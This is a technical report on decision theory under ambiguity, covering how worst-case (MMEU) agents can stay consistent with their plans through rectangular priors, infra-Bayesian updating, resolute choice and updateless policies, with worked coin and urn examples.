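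*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) makes the same point in general terms, describing rectangularity as a joint restriction on the set of priors and on how uncertainty unfolds. Suppose the agent in the urn example wants one set that works for news about yellow and for news about red. It could enlarge the set for news about yellow, then enlarge the result for news about red, and keep alternating, but the lowest chance of red would fall from 1/3 to 1/9, then to 1/81, and on towards zero. In the limit, the agent would treat every mix of colours as possible, including urns with no red balls. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) draws on a theorem by Andrew Ellis for a related result about statistical models in which every observation is always possible. In these models, a set of priors that is rectangular for one information structure cannot also be rectangular for the one in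 which the data arrive, unless the agent starts with a single prior.

In games, giving each player a rectangular set of beliefs about the other players' strategies cannot guarantee dynamic consistency in every case. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) shows this with an example in which two players have identical priors about a third player's actions.

A similar difficulty arises when the agent can choose whether to hear the news. Suppose the fair-coin agent uses the original set if it does not look and the enlarged set if it does. Not looking is then worth 5 cents and looking is worth nothing, so the agent will again pay to avoid looking. To be indifferent, it must use the enlarged set either way, which means turning down the 5 cents because of news it could have ignored.

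### Kosoy's factorization condition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, found a similar condition for agents that receive observations and rewards indefinitely. Under her rule, which she calls minimax and this report calls MMEU, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over a set of priors.

Let x be a history, a finite sequence of observations that the agent might see. Kosoy's set of priors factorizes at x if the agent's uncertainty about what follows x is separate from the rest of its uncertainty. More exactly, the agent's set must be built from two sets of distributions over streams. A distribution from the first set is combined with one from the second by drawing a stream from the first and, if it begins with x, replacing what follows x with a continuation drawn from the second. The agent's set must consist of all such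 priors, together with their mixtures and limits.

When the set factorizes, the worst-case reward of a policy is

min over μ₁ of [A(μ₁) + μ₁(x) × min over μ₂ of B(μ₂)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ come from the first and second sets, A is the expected reward outside the continuation of x, and B is the expected reward within it. What the agent does after x affects only B. If μ₁(x) is at least some positive number δ for every μ₁, raising the worst case of B by one unit raises the total by at least δ. A policy with the best overall worst case must therefore also have the best worst case from x onwards. This is the stage-by-stage argument again, applied at a single history.

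The set need not factorize at every step. Kosoy defines a set as factorizing everywhere if, under each of its priors, a stream almost surely passes through infinitely many histories at which the set factorizes. She builds such sets by giving the agent a set of beliefs about the next block of observations, then a fresh set about the block after that, and so on. An example is a casino that replaces its weighted coin every evening. The coin's bias stays fixed during the evening, so the agent may break a plan between two tosses, but at closing time it will still endorse its plan for the following evenings.

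Kosoy uses an example to illustrate why x must have a positive minimum probability. An agent first receives a $1 bonus with an unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. It then chooses between an action that pays $1 and one that pays nothing.

| Policy | Expected total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the second dollar | 1 + p | 1 |
| Take it only if no bonus came | 1 | 1 |

Both policies have the same worst case, because the first policy does worst when p is zero, and the agent then never receives a bonus to act on. Plain MMEU therefore permits the agent to throw away a dollar after receiving the bonus, even though taking it is better for every p above zero. A Bayesian certain that the bonus would never come would also be indifferent about what to do if it came, but the MMEU agent is indifferent even though almost every prior in its set gives the bonus some chance.

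Epstein and Schneider exclude such cases by assuming that every prior gives every event a positive probability, and Grünwald and Halpern likewise require that all observations be possible. Kosoy instead refines the decision rule. If p is at least some small ε, the first policy has a worst case of 1 + ε and the second still has one of 1, so the tie disappears. Her refinement, subagent perfect minimax, applies this idea to all histories. She takes a finite collection of histories that at least one prior allows, keeps only the priors that give each observation leading to one of these histories at least some small conditional probability, and finds a minimax policy for those priors. She then lets these minimum probabilities shrink to zero, and afterwards lets the collection grow until it includes every possible history. Any policy that is a limit of this process is subagent perfect.

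According to Kosoy, such a policy always exists and is also an ordinary minimax policy. She adds that where the set factorizes, the policy's continuation has the best worst case even if the history could have had probability zero. Her post does not include the proofs, though she offered to supply them. The idea resembles Reinhard Selten's work on games. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) explains that Selten required an equilibrium of a whole game to remain an equilibrium in every part that is itself a game, and that he obtained such equilibria by requiring stability under small perturbations.

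Subagent perfection does not help with the fair-coin conflict, because every prior already gives each result probability one half, so there is no neglected history to restore. The set does not factorize because the same h applies to both branches. Kosoy later developed a different update rule for agents whose sets do not factorize.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Rectangularity also matters in engineering and machine learning, where it determines whether a computer can find a minimax policy efficiently. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a robust version, the agent knows only that the rewards and probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, and it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total reward.

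*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines two kinds of rectangular set. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the possibilities for each pair of a state and an action are independent of those for every other pair. In an s-rectangular set, they are independent between states, but uncertainty about different actions in the same state may be linked. For both, the best worst-case value v satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps:

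v(s) = max min [reward now + γ × expected v(next state)],

where the maximum runs over the agent's ways of acting in s, the minimum runs over the uncertainty set, and γ is a discount factor below one. A computer can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses approach the true value.

The fair-coin example fits this model with "bet 1 on offer" and "bet 2 on offer" as two states. Both depend on the same unknown h, so an engineer must enlarge the set to use the equation, at the same cost of 5 cents. A robot's designer who does not know how slippery a floor is faces the same problem on a larger scale. A rectangular model lets each tile separately be as slippery as is worst for the robot, even if one spill covered them all.

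*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that without rectangularity, the general problem is strongly NP-hard, even for convex uncertainty sets, so no known method is fast in all cases. The error-shrinking procedure is also unavailable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that only rectangular sets permit a Bellman equation for all rewards, starting points and discount factors. They are also the only sets that always permit a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state.

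*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about the Bellman equation, then considers non-rectangular sets that permit one under narrower assumptions. Any such set can be replaced by a rectangular set without changing any policy's worst-case value. A designer who knows that one spill covers the whole floor therefore cannot use that knowledge to get a less pessimistic worst case from a set that still allows the problem to be solved one state at a time.

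## Can a different way of updating keep the agent to its plan?

An MMEU agent with a rectangular set of priors keeps to its plan, but it may have to adopt priors that it has no evidential reason to hold. It could instead keep its initial set and change how it updates. In Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's proposal, the agent drops some of its priors when news arrives. In the proposal by Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, the agent keeps them all, along with a record of what it expected from the possibilities that the news ruled out. Under either proposal the agent gives up separability, because what it does after the news depends partly on its earlier plan.

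### Updating only some of the priors

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) starts from a less ambiguous version of Ellsberg's urn. With the colours renamed to match the earlier examples, red has a known chance of 1/3, and the chance of black is between 1/4 and 5/12. As in Siniscalchi's version, the agent bets on red or black after hearing that the ball is not yellow, and a yellow ball pays either 0 or 1.

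| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case chance of winning, planning to bet on red | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Worst-case chance of winning, planning to bet on black | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Best plan | red | black |
| Chance of red after "not yellow", updating every prior | 4/9 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 4/7 |
| Resulting bet | red | red |
| Chance of red after "not yellow", updating only some priors | 1/2 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
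| Resulting bet | red | black |

Prior-by-prior updating breaks the plan when yellow pays 1. A rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler described in 1993 keeps only the priors that gave the news its highest probability. "Not yellow" is most probable when the chance of black is 5/12, so an agent using that rule bets on black in both problems and breaks the plan when yellow pays 0. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps both plans. If it planned to bet on red, it updates only the priors that make red at least as probable as black. If it planned to bet on black, it updates only those that make black at least as probable as red.

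Their general rule applies when an agent has planned g and then learns that an event E has occurred. A prior supports the plan if, under that prior, g has at least as high an expected utility as every available option that has the same payoffs as g when E does not occur. The agent must keep at least one supporting prior, r. It may also keep any other prior in its set under which g's expected utility given E is at least as high as it is under r. It then conditions the priors it has kept on E by Bayes' rule.

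After the news, the agent sticks to g because no alternative has a higher lowest value. The lowest value of g is its value under r, the least favourable prior that the agent kept, and every alternative is worth no more than g under r. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the agent can always find a suitable r if every prior gives E a positive probability and the agent can randomise among its options. They also prove that no other way of conditioning part of the set is consistent in their sense. When the set is rectangular, the version of their rule that keeps as many priors as possible agrees with prior-by-prior updating.

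In the fair-coin example, the agent plans to accept whichever bet comes up. After heads, only the priors with h of at least 5/11 support accepting bet 1. If the agent keeps all of these, bet 1 has a worst case of zero, and accepting is as good as refusing. After tails, it would keep the priors with h up to 6/11. But the fair coin's result is no evidence about the mystery coin, so the agent has learned nothing that counts against the values of h it drops. Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge this and suggest that consistency may be viewed psychologically as a form of rationalisation, in which the agent adopts beliefs that support its earlier choice.

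### Why the menu matters

In the urn problems above, an agent could believe after the news that red and black are equally likely. Both bets would then be equally good, so the agent could keep to its plan in either problem. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this solution by adding a hedge that pays 19/36 if the ball is red or black, and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. The hedge does not change the best plans. After the news, however, the agent's chosen colour must have a worst-case chance of at least 19/36 to match the hedge. The chance of red must therefore lie between 19/36 and 4/7 if yellow pays nothing, and between 4/9 and 17/36 if yellow pays 1. These ranges do not overlap, so the agent must believe different things about the same urn after the same news.

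They also prove that an MMEU agent cannot be consistent in every problem if its updated preferences depend only on its original preferences, the event and the chosen plan. The update must also depend on the other options that were available. An expected-utility maximiser's update need not depend on those options, and Bayes' rule is the only consistent update that doesn't.

An MMEU agent can at least ignore options that were clearly worse given E. It can also make its beliefs independent of which plan it chose by keeping only the priors that work for every plan that was equally good at the start. In one example, though, this leaves a single probability distribution and therefore no ambiguity.

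The consistency the agent gains is also fairly weak, because the rule preserves the plan it chose but not its whole original ranking. Suppose the agent can choose any mixture of two options in the same urn. One pays $1 on red and $2 on black, and the other pays $3 on red and nothing on black. Both pay $1 on yellow. The best plan mixes them equally, for $2 on red and $1 on black, with a worst-case value of $1.33. A more cautious mixture pays $1.50 on either colour, with a worst-case value of $1.29. To keep to its plan after learning "not yellow", the agent must evaluate it as if red and black were equally likely, which makes both mixtures worth $1.50. If the cautious mixture then unexpectedly paid a cent more, the agent would switch to it, despite having originally ranked it four cents lower.

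Hanany and Klibanoff show that if the agent remains an MMEU agent after the news, no way of updating always preserves its strict preferences or its ranking of all the options on the menu.

### Settling for partial consistency

Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, gives likelihood priority and asks for as much consistency as that allows. His agent has a set of plausible priors and a benchmark prior, which is its best guess. When news arrives, it first restricts attention to the plausible priors that gave the news the highest probability. It conditions these on the news and adopts the result closest to what Bayes' rule would have given from the benchmark. (Suleymanov measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.)

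Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 20 blue and 10 green. The agent's best guess is that there are 40 blue and 20 green. If it learns that a ball drawn from the urn is not green, it switches to the prior with 50 blue balls, because of the plausible priors, that one made the news most likely. Its probability for red becomes 3/8, whereas Bayes' rule applied to its best guess would give 3/7.

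Suppose the agent must now choose between a bet that pays $140 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is blue. Before the news, the red bet is worth $46.67 to the agent and the blue bet $44.44. After it hears "not green", they are worth $52.50 and $62.50, so it switches to blue. If it foresaw this switch, it would pay up to $2.22 not to hear the news. The agent maximises expected utility with a single prior at each moment, so its instability comes entirely from the way it updates.

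Suleymanov uses the rule to describe how people update, including those who neglect base rates or treat evidence against their beliefs as support for them. He cites an experiment in which about one in five participants with no aversion to ambiguity were dynamically inconsistent. Being as consistent as possible is not enough for an agent that wants to keep its plans.

### The infra-Bayesian update

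Kosoy and Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complex to model exactly. They wanted a worst-case rule with an update that would keep the agent's later choices consistent with its original ranking of plans.

Their agent represents its beliefs by a set of pairs (m, b). The first part, m, gives weights to the outcomes that are still possible. These weights need not add up to one. The second part, b, is a number that records the expected utility from the branches that the agent did not end up in. If m(f) is the sum of the utilities of option f weighted by m, the agent chooses the option that maximises

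min [m(f) + b], where the minimum runs over all pairs in the set.

An ordinary prior p starts as the pair (p, 0). When the agent learns E, it takes each pair (m, b), removes from m all the weight on outcomes outside E, and adds to b the expected utility of those outcomes, given what it planned to do there. Finally, it shifts and rescales all the pairs together. This plays the same role as making probabilities add up to one and does not affect the ranking of options.

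In the fair-coin example, suppose the coin has landed heads and the agent had planned to accept bet 2 if it landed tails. Heads had probability one half under every prior, so bet 1 now contributes ½(110h − 50) cents, and the tails branch contributes b = ½(110(1 − h) − 50) cents.

| | h = 0.4 | h = 0.6 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of bet 1 | −3 | +8 | |
| Recorded value of the tails branch, b | +8 | −3 | |
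| Accept bet 1 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Refuse bet 1 | +8 | −3 | −3 |

Accepting scores 5 cents under every prior, because any value of h that is bad for bet 1 is equally good for bet 2. Refusing scores −3 at worst, because nothing then offsets the recorded value of the tails branch. The agent therefore accepts, as it planned, and has no reason to pay to avoid looking at the fair coin.

The same bookkeeping protects the agent from Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, where the best plan was to exchange the flawed fair-coin bet only if the two coins matched. If the referee announces that the coins differ, keeping the flawed bet scores $49.50 under every prior, while exchanging it scores $40 at worst. The agent keeps its bet, so it has no reason to pay a dollar at the start. Like the method in the 2012 LessWrong post, this one avoids the money pump by violating Learning Elimination.

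Keeping the weights unnormalised also lets the agent use evidence that prior-by-prior updating wastes. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, a signal has a 99% chance under one prior and a 1% chance under the other, and prior-by-prior updating left the agent tossing a coin. The infra-Bayesian agent gives the remaining outcomes a total weight of 0.99 under the first prior and 0.01 under the second. If it planned to predict 1 after either signal, sticking to that prediction scores 0.98 under both priors, while tossing a coin scores about 0.50 in the worst case.

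### What the consistency result requires

Let V(f, g) be the worst-case value, at the start, of a plan that leads to f if E occurs and to g otherwise. Let V(f | E, g) be the value of f after the infra-Bayesian update. Kosoy and Diffractor prove that

V(f, g) = V(0, g) + P × V(f | E, g), where P = V(1, g) − V(0, g).

Here 0 and 1 stand for getting a utility of 0 or 1 if E occurs. Neither P nor V(0, g) depends on f, so as long as P is positive, the agent ranks its options after the news in the same order as it ranked the corresponding plans beforehand. In the fair-coin example, with cents as the unit, V(0, g) is −3 and P is one half. The updated values are 16 for accepting and 0 for refusing, and the formula converts these back to the original 5 and −3.

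This is stronger than Hanany and Klibanoff's guarantee because it covers the whole ranking of what to do after E. It avoids their impossibility result because the agent is no longer an ordinary MMEU agent after the news. An MMEU agent that values every cent equally would value a doubled bet at twice as much. The infra-Bayesian agent that has seen heads values bet 1 at 16 cents but a doubled bet 1 at only 10, because it wants just enough of bet 1 to balance the bet it would have taken on tails. Its ranking matches a rule that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler used in 1992, under which an agent choosing between two options after E prefers the one it would have preferred at the start, holding fixed what it planned to do if E didn't happen.

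The result depends on the agent's plan elsewhere. If the agent had planned to refuse bet 2 on tails, b would be zero and accepting bet 1 after heads would score −3 at worst, so the agent would refuse it. The agent would therefore stick to a plan to accept either bet, which is worth 5 cents, but also to a plan to refuse both, which is worth nothing. The update keeps the agent to whichever plan it has, but the agent must find the better plan some other way.

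The update also depends on the agent's utility function, since b is an amount of utility. A Bayesian can update its beliefs without reference to its goals, whereas two infra-Bayesian agents with the same priors and evidence generally end up with different sets of pairs if their goals differ. One reader of the original posts asked what fact about the world could then make such a set correct. Kosoy replied that an ordinary set of priors amounts to a claim that the true distribution is in the set, while a set of pairs gives a minimum expected utility that varies with the true distribution. The pairs are therefore not beliefs in the usual sense.

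P must be positive, which excludes cases where the agent's worst-case score is the same however well or badly things go after E. Kosoy and Diffractor compare this to conditioning on an event of probability zero. The update also preserves ties. In Kosoy's bonus example, taking and refusing the second dollar still have the same score after the update, so the update does not stop the agent from refusing it.

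### Should lost branches count?

Once the fair coin has landed heads, the agent will never be offered bet 2. It could refuse bet 1 and be sure to lose nothing. Instead it accepts it, with a worst-case expected loss of 6 cents, because of what it would have expected if the coin had landed tails. A reader of the original posts objected to this kind of reasoning, asking why the earlier self should be right about the choice and the present self wrong.

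Kosoy answered that one could similarly ask Bayesians why, if priors are subjective, an agent's present beliefs should be tied to its past ones by Bayes' rule. She thinks it is still worth asking how an agent would behave if its earlier self could enforce its view. Her main reason for wanting consistency comes from learning theory. Researchers judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which here means the reward it loses compared with the best policy. They state guarantees about regret relative to the agent's starting beliefs, so an algorithm designed to meet those guarantees should stay consistent with those beliefs.

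The comparison with Bayesians holds only in part. For an agent with one prior, b adds the same number to every option's score, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. A Bayesian can therefore keep its plans without considering lost branches, whereas an MMEU agent generally can't. The argument from learning is better. It gives a reason for consistency to a designer who wants a guarantee that holds from the start, but little reason to an agent that already knows the coin landed heads and cares only about what happens next.

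Kosoy also accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later self more than its present one. For instance, an agent that learns by running computations may change its beliefs about the outside world in ways the usual rule does not allow. Such changes should not be predictable, because an agent that could predict its new beliefs would already have adopted them. If the agent treats the results of its computations as evidence, the usual rule applies again.

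Another reader asked for a weaker requirement, under which the agent only has to avoid losing too much through inconsistency. Diffractor thought such a requirement would be very interesting but did not have one.

### Could a learning agent use another rule?

An infra-Bayesian agent can give ordinary prior weights to many hypotheses, each of which describes some features of the world and leaves others open, so it does not have to treat everything as ambiguous. When news arrives, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by that hypothesis's value of P, much as a Bayesian multiplies by the probability of the news. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference, such as one where a meteor is about to kill it, does not affect its choices.

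Kosoy defends the worst-case rule because it allows a guarantee about the agent's performance. If the agent is patient enough and can learn the hypotheses it considers, and one of them is true of its environment, it will get at least about as much utility as that hypothesis guarantees. Judging options by their best case gives no comparable guarantee. Kosoy also says that minimax regret reduces to ordinary maximin if the hypotheses can depend on the utility function.

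She has since asked whether another rule could replace maximin without making learning impossible. A class of hypotheses is learnable under a decision rule if a single policy, chosen without knowing which hypothesis holds, does nearly as well under each hypothesis as the best policy for that hypothesis. The shortfall must shrink to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

Maximin meets this condition for a broad class of environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A weighted average of an option's best and worst cases, with fixed weights, does too. The condition also seems to hold for any rule that scores an option higher when more distributions are possible, but such rules in effect assume that nature will help the agent, and Kosoy finds them uninteresting. A rule that adds the worst cases for two different reward functions generally fails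 the condition.

Kosoy does not know whether any other kinds of rule pass. If none do, she thinks this would be a new argument for maximin, based on a condition that, as far as she knows, nobody has used to derive a decision rule. But the argument would be incomplete, because the condition would still allow every weighted average of the best and worst cases, including those that put most of the weight on the best.

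The guarantees are still limited. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers known regret bounds for decision processes in which sets of probabilities govern how the state changes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though it describes the approach as promising.

### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so the agent only needs to store and update the corner points of the set of pairs. At each step it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list, acts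 on the policy with the best value, and updates.

Aryal and colleagues first checked the program on four two-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of paying out. With a single pair in its set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one. They then told the agent only that arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every step. It always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian comparison agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose arm 1. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more, because it has been told nothing that would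 let it infer future payouts from past ones.

A third experiment allowed some learning. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also produce a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over the arms but treated whether its world was risky as ambiguous. The table gives results for agents that always chose the arm with the highest current value.

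| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian had. Aryal and colleagues tried only these two extreme priors. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a moderate probability might also have been cautious enough to avoid the trap.

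They also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. But the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no beliefs to update.

None of these experiments compares the infra-Bayesian update with prior-by-prior updating, or gives the agent a multi-stage plan that it might abandon. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems to future work. They also note that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so it does not yet show the kind of learning guarantee that Kosoy uses to justify the update.

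## Does choosing a whole plan in advance make the agent stable?

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan by keeping a record of the branches its observations have ruled out. An agent that never re-evaluates its options doesn't need this record, because it compares complete plans once, using its original set of priors, and carries out the best one whatever it learns later. In resolute choice, the agent adopts a plan at some moment and then sticks to it, while in updateless choice it decides once how to respond to every observation it might ever receive.

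### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen set out the theory of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, asks how an agent could put it into practice. His example combines a fair coin with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If we set the small bonus in his example at $1, the agent can go one of two ways:

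- Down: it gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- Up: it sees the coin and then picks a bet. One bet pays $100 on red. The other pays $2 for certain, plus $100 on black if the coin landed heads or on yellow if it landed tails.

| Plan | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|
| Down | $34.33 |
| Up, then red after either result | $33.33 |
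| Up, then black after heads and yellow after tails | $35.33 |

The last plan pays $1 more than going down, whatever the coin and the ball turn out to be. But once the coin has landed heads, the urn may contain no black balls, so the bet on black has a worst case of $2 and the agent prefers red. The same happens with yellow after tails. A sophisticated agent foresees this and goes down, while a resolute agent goes up and gets the extra dollar. (Jaffray's agent uses Choquet expected utility, a related rule that weights events by numbers that need not add up to one. An MMEU agent that treats every mix of black and yellow as possible makes the same choices.)

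Jaffray then changes what happens elsewhere in the problem. Suppose the second bet is on black after tails as well, and going down pays nothing. The best plan is now to go up and bet on red after either result. After heads, the agent has the same evidence and the same two bets as before, but it now picks red instead of black. A resolute agent therefore violates separability.

Resolute choice can also require an impractical amount of computation. If an agent can take either of two actions after each of 100 possible observations, it has 2^100 plans to compare, or about 10^30. Working backwards from the last choice avoids comparing them all, but this method relies on separability. Jaffray's other worry is the psychological one of why the agent should obey a plan that it would no longer choose.

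Jaffray answers by treating the agent as a series of selves with largely shared interests. McClennen had described resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", and having the later selves obey the first is only one such arrangement. In Jaffray's least demanding version, each self must avoid actions that belong only to dominated plans. (One plan dominates another if its outcome is never worse and sometimes better.) To find undominated plans, he assigns positive weights to the possible events and works backwards to the plan with the highest weighted average, then repeats this with other weights. The agent then makes a sophisticated choice among the actions that these plans use.

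This agent never pays to avoid information, because it can always get the information for free and ignore it. But Jaffray shows that it can still end up with a dominated plan by combining actions from different undominated plans. It also does poorly in the fair-coin example, where a fair coin decides whether the bookmaker offers a bet on heads or tails of a mystery coin. Suppose it costs 1 cent not to look at the fair coin. Looking and then accepting whichever bet is offered dominates paying the cent, so the agent looks. But refusing the bet after looking is also part of an undominated plan, so the agent may refuse and end up with nothing, although paying the cent was worth 4 cents by its own worst-case rule.

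Jaffray's stronger version builds the plan from the end, keeping only continuations that belong to some undominated plan. The resulting plan is always undominated, but a self may have to accept a continuation it dislikes. Jaffray therefore suggests a limit on how much each self will give up. In the fair-coin example, the self that sees heads must accept a worst case of −6 cents instead of 0. If its limit is below 6 cents, the agent cannot carry out the plan to accept either bet.

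### Updateless choice

An updateless agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and uses an observation only to determine which part of the policy to carry out. It therefore doesn't need a later self to obey an earlier one. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 for agents that maximise expected utility. The MMEU version ranks policies by their lowest expected utility over the original set of priors.

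In the fair-coin example, the best policy is to accept whichever bet is offered, which is worth 5 cents whatever the mystery coin's chance of heads, h. The agent therefore accepts bet 1 when the fair coin lands heads. If it repeated the calculation then, it would get the same answer, because it would compare the same policies under the same priors. Looking at the fair coin doesn't make it worse off, so it won't pay to avoid looking. In Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, it carries out the plan worth $49.50 and keeps its dollar.

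This policy also does better in the long run. If someone tosses both coins afresh 1,000 times, accepting every bet earns about $50 on average for any value of h, while an agent that looks each time and refuses earns nothing.

The agent also has no reason to replace itself with one that follows a different policy. As long as results depend only on what an agent does, any successor would carry out a policy that the agent has already considered, and none of those policies has a higher worst case than the one it chose. This removes the conflict that made the MMEU agent want to change itself, but it leaves open whether the agent is now effectively an expected-utility maximiser.

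### Least favourable priors

A mathematical result suggests that it has, at least within any one problem. John von Neumann proved the first version of the minimax theorem in 1928. Let σ be a plan that may use random choices, let p be a prior in a closed, convex set C, and suppose there are finitely many plans to randomise over. Then

max min EU(σ, p) = min max EU(σ, p),

where the maximum runs over plans and the minimum over priors. The left side is the most that the agent can guarantee. To find the right side, take the best plan for each prior and find the prior under which even that plan does as badly as possible. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior.

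If v is the common value, the agent's maximin plan is worth at least v under every prior, including the least favourable one. No plan is worth more than v under the least favourable prior, so for a Bayesian who holds that prior, no plan is better than the maximin plan.

The theorem requires that the agent can randomise. Suppose it may take bet 1 or bet 2 but not both. Without randomising, it refuses both, which no single prior can justify. If it can toss its own fair coin to choose a bet, its expected gain is 5 cents under every prior, which is also the best a Bayesian with h = 0.5 could do. But an MMEU agent needs resolution even to use its own coin, because if it re-evaluated after the toss, it would refuse the chosen bet.

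The least favourable prior depends on what the bookmaker offers:

| Offer | Maximin plan | Worst case | Values of h that justify the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bet 1 | Refuse | 0 | 0.4 to 5/11 |
| Only bet 2 | Refuse | 0 | 6/11 to 0.6 |
| A fair coin picks the bet | Accept either | 5 | 5/11 to 6/11 |

The agent acts like a Bayesian who thinks h is 0.4 when only bet 1 is on offer, and like one who thinks h is 0.6 when only bet 2 is on offer. No single prior therefore fits all of its choices.

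The implied prior can shift even if the agent might receive either bet. Suppose the bookmaker offers bet 1 with a known probability of 0.8 and bet 2 otherwise. The agent does best to accept bet 2 whenever it comes up, and bet 1 a quarter of the time. Its expected winnings are then

0.8 × ¼ × (110h − 50) + 0.2 × (60 − 110h) = 2 cents,

whatever h is. This matches a Bayesian with h = 5/11, who doesn't care whether he takes bet 1. If the two probabilities are swapped, the agent acts as if h were 6/11. A real Bayesian who thinks the offers are unrelated to the mystery coin would not change his estimate of h because the bookmaker changed how often he made each offer.

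### The 2014 exchange

In the comments on Soares's LessWrong post, one commenter used the fair-coin example to show that MMEU is unstable. Wei Dai replied that the fault seemed to lie in updating, and that one could probably design an updateless MMEU agent that would not want to change itself for this reason. The commenter doubted that such an agent would still be distinctive, arguing that if it chose its strategy once, before any updating, it would choose one that made it equivalent to a Bayesian, and that its aversion to ambiguity would appear only if it could update.

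Wei Dai answered with the example of an updateless MMEU agent that cares about a single world. In one case the agent faces just bet 1, and in another just bet 2. In the remaining case the world splits in two, and the agent faces bet 1 in one copy and bet 2 in the other. The designer does not know which will happen, but the agent can compute it before choosing. If the world splits, the agent accepts the bet in both copies; otherwise it refuses. No standard updateless agent with a single prior for the mystery coin would act this way in all three cases. Wei Dai conceded that a designer who already knew which offer was coming could build an expected-utility maximiser that acted the same way.

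The minimax theorem supports the commenter's claim about any one problem, and the coin supports Wei Dai's claim about a range of problems. The two claims differ in how much the agent works out before it chooses its policy. Wei Dai specified that his agent was not updateless about facts it could compute, so it treated each of the three cases as a separate problem. Suppose instead that it gave each case a probability of one third and chose one policy for all of them. Counting both copies' winnings, accepting in all three cases would be worth 6.7 cents for every h, while accepting only in the split world would be worth 3.3 cents. The agent would therefore accept in all three cases, as would a Bayesian with h = 0.5.

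Even a fully updateless agent can refuse both bets if it doesn't know how the bookmaker chooses which to offer. Suppose its set of priors allows any probability for each offer. Accepting bet 1 could then cost it 6 cents in expectation, because the bookmaker might always offer bet 1 and h might be 0.4. Bet 2 carries the same risk if h is 0.6, so the best policy is to refuse whichever bet is offered. The prior that justifies this policy gives a one-half chance to "bet 1 is offered and h is 0.4" and a one-half chance to "bet 2 is offered and h is 0.6". A Bayesian with this prior treats the offer of a bet as evidence that the bet is unfavourable, as would a Bayesian who suspects that the bookmaker knows how the coin landed.

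The updateless MMEU agent therefore differs from an expected-utility maximiser, but the difference is visible only across several problems. The MMEU agent's apparent prior changes with the payoffs, whereas a Bayesian uses the same prior in every problem.

### Is independence a mistake?

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, goes further than Wei Dai. In a December 2022 comment on the LessWrong post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he called the concept of expected-utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where it would have observed something else. He pointed to an essay by Yudkowsky in which an agent sees how a coin landed and then considers only the chances that remain. In Garrabrant's view, "Reflectively stable agents are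 updateless", so they keep caring about those other worlds.

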